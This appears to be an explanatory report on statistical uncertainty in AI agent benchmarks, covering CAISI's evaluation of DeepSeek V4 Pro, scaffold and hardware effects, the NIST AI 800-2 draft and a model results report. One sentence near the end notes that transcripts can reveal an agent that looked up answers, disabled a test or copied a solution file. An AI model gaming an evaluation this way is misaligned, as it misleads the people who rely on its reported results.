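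Imputation can work with little data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted IRT to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could then predict a model's performance from 1% to 3% of the questions. CAISI had at most 35 models from which to estimate the difficulty of each hacking challenge. Its prediction also assumes that the same challenges are hard for V4 Pro as for other models. If V4 Pro is weak at a technique that many of the missing tasks require, its imputed score will be too high.

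An imputed score adds no evidence about the model beyond the results used to predict it. CAISI marks the 32% with a footnote in both reports and gives it no standard error in the second, so readers can tell that it isn't an ordinary measurement. The hacking domain still makes up a fifth of the combined score, and V4 Pro's result in that domain is based on fewer tasks than readers might infer from the table.

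### Can IRT handle AI benchmarks?

An exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, whereas a benchmark usually has a few dozen models and thousands of tasks. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied whether standard item response theory (IRT) software can handle so few models and so many tasks. They simulated results under three common versions of IRT, using realistic task properties and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the values they had put in. They tried 18,000 combinations of conditions.

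The older methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual tasks when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are plausible for CAISI's data, which covers only 35 models. Many of these are probably closely related and similar in ability, because a few companies build most of the leading models.

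This doesn't show that CAISI's combined scores are wrong. The one-parameter version has fewer quantities to estimate than the alternatives, so it should be less fragile with 35 models, and CAISI chose it for its simplicity and predictive performance. But CAISI hasn't published a measure of that performance. In May it promised a longer description of the method. The July appendix adds a few details, mainly about the trend lines.

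*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, cited here as *Position* (2025), raises a more philosophical objection, that ability in IRT is a quantity defined by a statistical model and not the share of tasks solved. Two language models with the same accuracy can get different abilities if they fail on tasks with different discrimination. The one-parameter version avoids this problem, because two models that ran the same tasks and have the same weighted score always get the same ability. But when models ran different tasks, as V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini did, equal scores can still give different abilities, because the abilities then depend on the estimated difficulty of the tasks each model missed.

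### Eight months behind, or three, or five

CAISI based its eight-month estimate on GPT-5, the American model that performs about as well as V4 Pro, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looks about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper gives a longer lag than these results suggest, about three to six months, according to McGuire in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

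Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. If GPT-5 also stands near 800 points, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5, or about 57 points a month. A margin of 28 points then equals about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, and CAISI has the stronger case on it. CAISI fixed its suite of nine benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results. Two of the nine are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them, deliberately or by accident, and V4 Pro did much worse than the leading American models on both.

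Even within hacking, the lag varies with the type of task. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. UK AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4 Pro and was not at the frontier at the time. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

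The evaluation found a gap of eight months at one moment, which can't show whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* nevertheless presented it as evidence that Chinese models are losing ground. The research group Epoch AI used a separate index that merges many benchmarks and found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, so a lag of eight months looks fairly normal.

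### Scaffolds and token budgets

CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely reasons are its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), scaffold and token budget. It measured 74% for V4 Pro, while Vals AI's September leaderboard lists 96.4%. CAISI's standard error was 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 79%. Testing on more tasks would have narrowed that interval but not closed the gap between the two scores.

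Both scores could be correct, because an agent includes its scaffold and budget, and the two organizations may have measured different agents. It would be a mistake to read 74% as the rate at which V4 Pro fixes bugs in general, or as the best it can do.

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. An evaluator who wants to compare models can run them all in the same simple scaffold, as CAISI did. To find out how much a model can achieve, Epoch AI recommends using the leading commercial products. Adapting the scaffold to each model would show each at its best, but would make it hard to tell whether a high score came from the model or the scaffold.

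Using the same scaffold for every model removes its effect from a comparison only if it changes every model's score by about the same amount. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one scaffold nearly halved Devstral-2's success rate but slightly raised DeepSWE-preview's. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by only one point on SWE-bench Verified and three on PortBench, so their order on these two benchmarks could easily depend on the scaffold.

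Budgets can also favor some models. A limit of 500,000 weighted tokens hurts a model that reasons at length more than one that reasons briefly, and CAISI ran V4 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting. Raising the limit would show whether this matters. UK AISI raised the limit for its short hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, on a larger set of 96 tasks, and V4 Pro still matched the same American model. CAISI has not reported a similar check for its own budgets.

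### Hardware limits and model providers

Anthropic discovered the effect of hardware by accident. Its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced this as a strict limit and shut down any run that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system allowed runs to exceed it briefly.

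Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Memory and processing power | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

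Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs were going to fail anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4, so most of the gain came from the heavier software the agent could now run. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing a large set of data science software. Under the strict limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A strict limit therefore favors agents that use fewer resources, and which agent scores higher may depend on the machine.

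Anthropic stresses that this variation comes on top of the ordinary confidence interval, and suggests being skeptical of leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench has since adopted the method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, chose limits that don't affect the results, and gave every task eight hours. This changes what the benchmark measures, so agents need a new run to get a comparable score. The output limit still matters for at least one model. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded it, and the maintainers had not switched on a longer one that might have helped.

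The company that hosts a model can also lower its score. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, with four runs each, and every model's scores differed by host. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, and some returned empty or truncated answers. One ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, so its scores were the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted all such errors as failures here, which it doesn't do in its regular evaluations. New models had more of these problems than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators, who want to test models as soon as they come out.

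CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented servers rather than through an outside host, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty installation. This is a good check, but GPQA-Diamond needs one answer per question and no tools, so it wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only when the model calls tools or works through a very long conversation.

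### A narrow interval in the wrong place

Suppose an agent would solve 80% of tasks like those in a benchmark under the conditions a buyer has in mind, but the evaluator's memory limit lowers this to 74%. Adding tasks narrows the interval but leaves this 6-point error unchanged:

| Tasks, one run each | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval contains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% to 86% | 84% |
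| 500 | 70% to 78% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 73% to 75% | Almost never |

With 50 tasks, the interval is wide enough to hide the problem. With 5,000, it is narrow and almost certainly excludes the rate the buyer cares about. The statistics are sound, since all three intervals contain 74% about as often as they should, but they estimate the agent's rate under the evaluator's memory limit.

The same reasoning applies to V4 Pro's score of 800 ± 28. If its success rate on a task drops from 50% to 44%, its odds of success fall by about a fifth, which is 42 points on CAISI's scale. A set-up that had this effect on V4 Pro on every benchmark, but didn't affect the other models, would lower its score by more than the published margin. That change is far smaller than the 460-point gap to GPT-5.5, but it would be enough to reverse the order of two models whose scores were slightly closer than those of V4 Pro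 and GPT-5.4 mini.

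## The NIST AI 800-2 draft and what a results report should state

NIST AI 800-2 is CAISI's draft advice on how to run benchmarks and report the results, for agents as well as plain language models. NIST published it on January 30, 2026, three months before CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and took comments until March 31. NIST calls the practices preliminary, and adopting them is voluntary.

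NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 as of early December 2026. Its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* does not mention one, and in July an international guide for evaluators still linked to the January draft.

### What the draft advises

The draft has nine practices in three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft's coverage of agents, which includes the scaffold, rules for when an open-ended task should stop, and limits on tokens, time and cost.

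According to a comment by Princeton University researchers, Practice 3.1, on uncertainty, names two sources of variation that add up: randomness in the language model's output and variation from a hypothetical new draw of tasks. These correspond to W/(nK) and B/n, the two terms in the variance of a score. The draft also warns that a calculation may leave out the prompt format or the conditions in which the agent works, and that changes in these can shift scores randomly or systematically. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors.

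Practice 3.2 advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each task as well as totals. It describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what the agent did, as an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should make qualified claims, which go no further than the evaluation supports. For example, they could report that an agent fixed 60% of the 100 bugs in a test within two hours each, but not that it can do 60% of a programmer's work.

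The draft covers the number of runs per task elsewhere, among the settings for scoring. According to the Princeton researchers, it treats this choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### Should repeated runs be a requirement?

The Princeton University researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of an evaluation protocol rather than an optional setting. They argue that accuracy alone does not distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one, whose failures a company cannot plan around. A single success may also be luck, so they advise against presenting single-run results as proof that an agent is reliable.

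Whether the Princeton argument is right depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. For generalized accuracy, the draft's trade-off is the right way to choose the number of runs. In the earlier example, 500 runs gave a standard error of 3.5 points when spread over 100 tasks and 2.2 points when each run was a new task. If more tasks were available, a rule of five runs per task would make that evaluator use its runs inefficiently. For consistency, the Princeton argument is decisive, because running each task once can't show whether the agent would repeat its results, however many tasks there are.

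A better rule would tie the number of runs to the claim. An evaluator who reports only an average over similar tasks could run each task once. One who claims that an agent is consistent, or that it can handle a particular task, would have to repeat runs and report how many there were. NIST could add this to Practice 3.3 without setting a minimum number of runs for everyone.

The researchers also recommend stating whether the agent will assist a person or work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but far too low for an agent working alone. They consider transcripts necessary for judging safety, as well as useful for reproducing results. An accuracy score counts a wrong charge or refund the same as a harmless failure. In their study, the researchers used a language model to search customer service transcripts for broken rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most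 common violation for every model tested.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organizations argue in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the most consequential decision is what to measure, which comes before the statistics. NFHA tested the draft on language models that recommend houses to buyers. Automated scoring missed invented answers and faulty prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw data. NFHA also found that an evaluation can break when a company retires the language model used for grading, which is a good reason to name the grader and its version in a report.

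The organizations want separate results for each group that civil rights law protects, which requires more data. If an evaluator splits 100 tasks into five groups of 20, the standard error for each group is 2.2 times as large as for the whole. Tests for unequal treatment can do without much of the extra data, because the evaluator can give the model the same request several times and change only the buyer's race. Comparing these paired results cancels out the difficulty of the request.

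### The international guide

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and from the European Union. Its members agreed on a list of key practices in February, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) links that list to CAISI's work on the 800-2 draft. The full guide followed on July 24, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

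The network is more direct about repeated runs than the draft appears to be. It tells evaluators to run several trials of each item to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the results vary. The budget can limit the number of trials, but evaluators should record the number they chose. They should also use a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many items they need, and report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent.

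The network also asks evaluators to state how they combine the trials of an item. An average over trials, a majority vote and pass@k measure different things. With five trials, an item that the agent solves twice scores 0.4 in an average, 0 in a majority vote and 1 in pass@5.

The international guide does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. The network notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, but for questions about scaffolds and reliability it refers readers to other sources, including the Princeton study and NIST AI 800-2, which is still a draft. Without guidance on interpretation, an evaluator can follow the advice to run several trials and still calculate the standard error as if every trial were a new task.

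Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. The network rightly warns them not to do this on the tasks they use for the final result, but that advice is hard to follow on a small agent benchmark. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final evaluation. On a 100-task benchmark, that leaves about 25 tasks for the final evaluation. With five runs each, the standard error for generalized accuracy in the earlier example would roughly double, from 3.5 points to 6.9.

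The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. For agents, ten or twenty tuning tasks may reveal most of the problems with a prompt. An evaluator who takes the tuning tasks from another benchmark can keep all 100 tasks for the result.

### What the EU Code asks, and of whom

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the only one of these documents with a direct link to legal duties. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

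Each of these has a statistical side. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure, rather than a faulty grader or a lucky pass. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. This goes further than generalized accuracy, because a random sample of artificial tasks supports claims only about other artificial tasks. Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result, within a stated margin because agents' scores vary. If the report omits the standard error, a second evaluator cannot tell whether a 3-point difference is a failure to reproduce the result.

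These three criteria do not specify a number of runs or a type of interval, so a developer could meet them with careful statistics or try to argue that a single pass was enough.

The Code applies to AI developers that sign it, and signing is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Those developers have duties under the Act whether they sign or not, and the Code gives them a recognized way to show that they comply. The Code places no reporting duty on universities, benchmark makers or companies that only buy an agent.

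### How often published results include uncertainty

In its letter, NFHA cites a November 2025 Guardian article about a review in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covered research papers that introduced benchmarks, so it does not show how often leaderboards or system cards, the reports AI companies publish with new models, include uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks also tested language models on questions, so agent benchmarks may report uncertainty more or less often.

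CAISI's own May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and July report on GLM-5.2 both came out after the draft, but neither gave something as basic as the number of runs per task. Leaderboards such as Terminal-Bench and Senior SWE-Bench do set or state a number of runs.

SpatialBench, a benchmark of 146 problems in which agents analyze spatial biology data, uses a simple method that works. It runs each agent on each problem three times, averages the three results for each problem, then calculates a confidence interval from how much the problem averages vary.

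The interval therefore uses the standard error for generalized accuracy, which treats the problem, not the run, as the unit of analysis. If the problems varied as much as the tasks in the earlier 100-task example, this method would give a standard error of 3.1 points. Treating all 438 runs as independent would give 2.3 points, which is too small for a claim about similar problems. The method assumes that the problems are unrelated. If several problems were about the same dataset, a clustered standard error would be needed.

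### A model report for 100 tasks and five runs each

The following report compares an agent with an older version. Its results are invented and based on the 100-task example, in which the agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time.

| Entry | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Generalized accuracy: the success rate expected on bug reports from similar open-source projects |
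| Tasks | 103 in the benchmark, each from a different project. We excluded 3 before running any agent because the official solution failed its own tests |
| Runs per task | 5 |
| Failed or missing runs | A server fault stopped 6 of 500 runs. We repeated all 6, as planned in advance, and 4 succeeded |
| Estimate | 60.0% (300 of 500 runs) |
| Uncertainty | Standard error 3.5 points, from the standard deviation of the 100 task averages divided by √100. 95% interval: 53% to 67% |
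| Consistency | pass^5 is 30%: the agent solved 30 tasks in all five runs. 95% Wilson interval: 22% to 40% |
| Paired difference | 4.0 points above the older version on the same tasks. Standard error 2.8 points, 95% interval −1.5 to 9.5 points |
| Scaffold and budget | Names and versions of the model, provider, scaffold and grader. Limits of 2 hours and 1 million tokens per run, 16 GB of memory, no internet access |
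| Configurations tried | Four prompts, tested on 20 tasks from another benchmark. We chose one before running these 100 tasks |
| Data | A public file with one row per run. Transcripts available to researchers on request |

The target quantity comes first because the standard error depends on it. For benchmark accuracy, the same 60% would have a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval from 57% to 63%. If a report gives only "60% ± 3.5", readers also can't tell whether 3.5 is a standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval. CAISI used the ± sign for intervals in May and for standard errors in July.

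Excluding tasks can change a score as much as improving the agent. If the evaluator drops ten tasks that the agent never solved from a set of 100, a score of 60% becomes 67%. Readers can judge whether the results influenced an exclusion if the report states why and when it was made. The report also says that each task comes from a different project, because the simple standard error would be too small if many tasks came from the same project.

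Readers can use the number of runs to judge how much of the uncertainty comes from chance in individual runs. They also need it to interpret pass^5, and without it they could mistake the five attempts in the score for five attempts in the evaluation.

Crashed runs need their own entry because an evaluator could defensibly count them as failures, repeat them or leave them out. Counting the six as failures would give a score of 59.2%, and counting them as successes would give 60.4%. If the evaluator could not repeat them, the true score would lie between those figures. The choice hardly matters with six crashes, but 50 would widen the range to 10 points. Repeating runs can also hide a fault in the agent. An agent that uses too much memory may crash its own server, and a buyer with the same server would see those crashes as failures.

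The estimate appears with its counts so that readers can check the percentage. The method used to calculate the standard error should appear beside it, because readers who see 300 successes in 500 runs could otherwise treat all runs as independent and calculate a smaller standard error. A hierarchical model would also be reasonable here, but the report should then state the priors and include the plain average.

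pass^5 tells a buyer something that the average conceals: the agent reliably solves fewer than a third of the tasks. Since the evaluator ran each task exactly five times, each task counts as either a success or a failure for this purpose, and the ordinary Wilson formula gives the interval. The 30 tasks are not a list of jobs that the agent will always do correctly. In this example, the agent has a 90% success rate on nearly all of them, and five successes in a row are partly luck.

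The comparison with the older version needs a paired standard error. A reader who had only the two agents' separate standard errors would calculate a standard error of about 4.9 points for the difference instead of 2.8. Even with the smaller paired error, the interval for the difference includes zero. A qualified claim would be that the new version scored higher on these tasks, but that the evidence is too weak to conclude that it is better at similar ones.

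The scaffold and budget are part of the agent under test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record the provider and the exact version of the evaluation code. The report includes the memory limit because changing it alone moved a score by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench.

An undisclosed search through prompts can inflate a score even when the evaluator is honest. If an evaluator runs four equally good prompts five times each on the 100 tasks and reports the highest average score, that score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. With one run per task, it will be about 4 points too high. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of tasks removes this bias, and listing the prompts tried lets readers see how much effort went into the result. Listing them also makes comparisons fairer, since an evaluator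 who tried four prompts for the new version and none for the old one has favored the new version.

A written plan from before the test is the best evidence that an evaluator made these choices in advance. The network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. It recommends writing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work with the model. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Two of the researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office, but that does not make the protocol EU policy.

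The results file is the easiest item to provide and perhaps the most useful. It needs only 500 rows, each with a task number, run number and result. Anyone can use it to recalculate the standard error, group related tasks or compute pass^3. Another team can also test its own agent on the same tasks and make a paired comparison, which it can't do from a published percentage. The network considers averages insufficient on their own and asks evaluators to keep full logs.

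Transcripts can show that an agent found the answer online, disabled a test or copied a solution file left on the machine, none of which appears in the 500 rows. They are harder to publish than the rows because they also contain the tasks and often their solutions, and future models may train on them. Giving researchers access on request is a reasonable compromise for a private benchmark. Publishing transcripts is less of a concern when the benchmark is already public.

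A news report or a sales page has no room for the table, but it can give the essentials in one sentence: "On 100 bug reports, with five attempts at each, the agent succeeded 60% of the time (95% interval for similar bugs: 53% to 67%) and solved 30 of the bugs every time." The Box Commons notes that insurers already use evaluation results to price coverage for companies that run AI systems. Such readers may never open the technical report, so the sentence itself needs to include the interval.

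### What a team with one run per task can report

A team that can afford only one full pass can still report most of the items in the table at no extra cost, including the target quantity, the exclusions, the crashed runs, the scaffold, the budget and the prompts it tried. It can also publish 100 rows instead of 500.

The team can also report a valid interval for generalized accuracy. If the agent solves 60 of the 100 tasks, the Wilson interval is 50–69%. Five runs per task narrowed the interval to 53–67%, at five times the cost. For benchmark accuracy, the team can say only that the standard error is at most 4.9 points.

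The team can still compare two agents, but the evidence is weak. Suppose the new version solves 18 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 14 that the old one solves. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven across those 32 tasks would occur about 60% of the time. The team should publish the 18 and the 14, because readers can't work them out from the 4-point gap alone.

The team cannot report pass^k for any k above 1, or say that the agent is consistent. It can get a first impression of consistency by rerunning 20 randomly chosen tasks once each, for a total of 120 runs. In this example, about 6 of the 20 results would change. The expected share of changed results is 2W, so the estimate of W would be about 0.15. This estimate is very rough, since the 95% interval for the share runs from about 15% to 52%, but it is enough to distinguish this agent from one whose results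 never change.

The 20 tasks have to be chosen at random. If a team repeats only the failed tasks and counts any new successes, its score becomes pass@2. For this agent, that would raise the published figure from 60% to about 75%.
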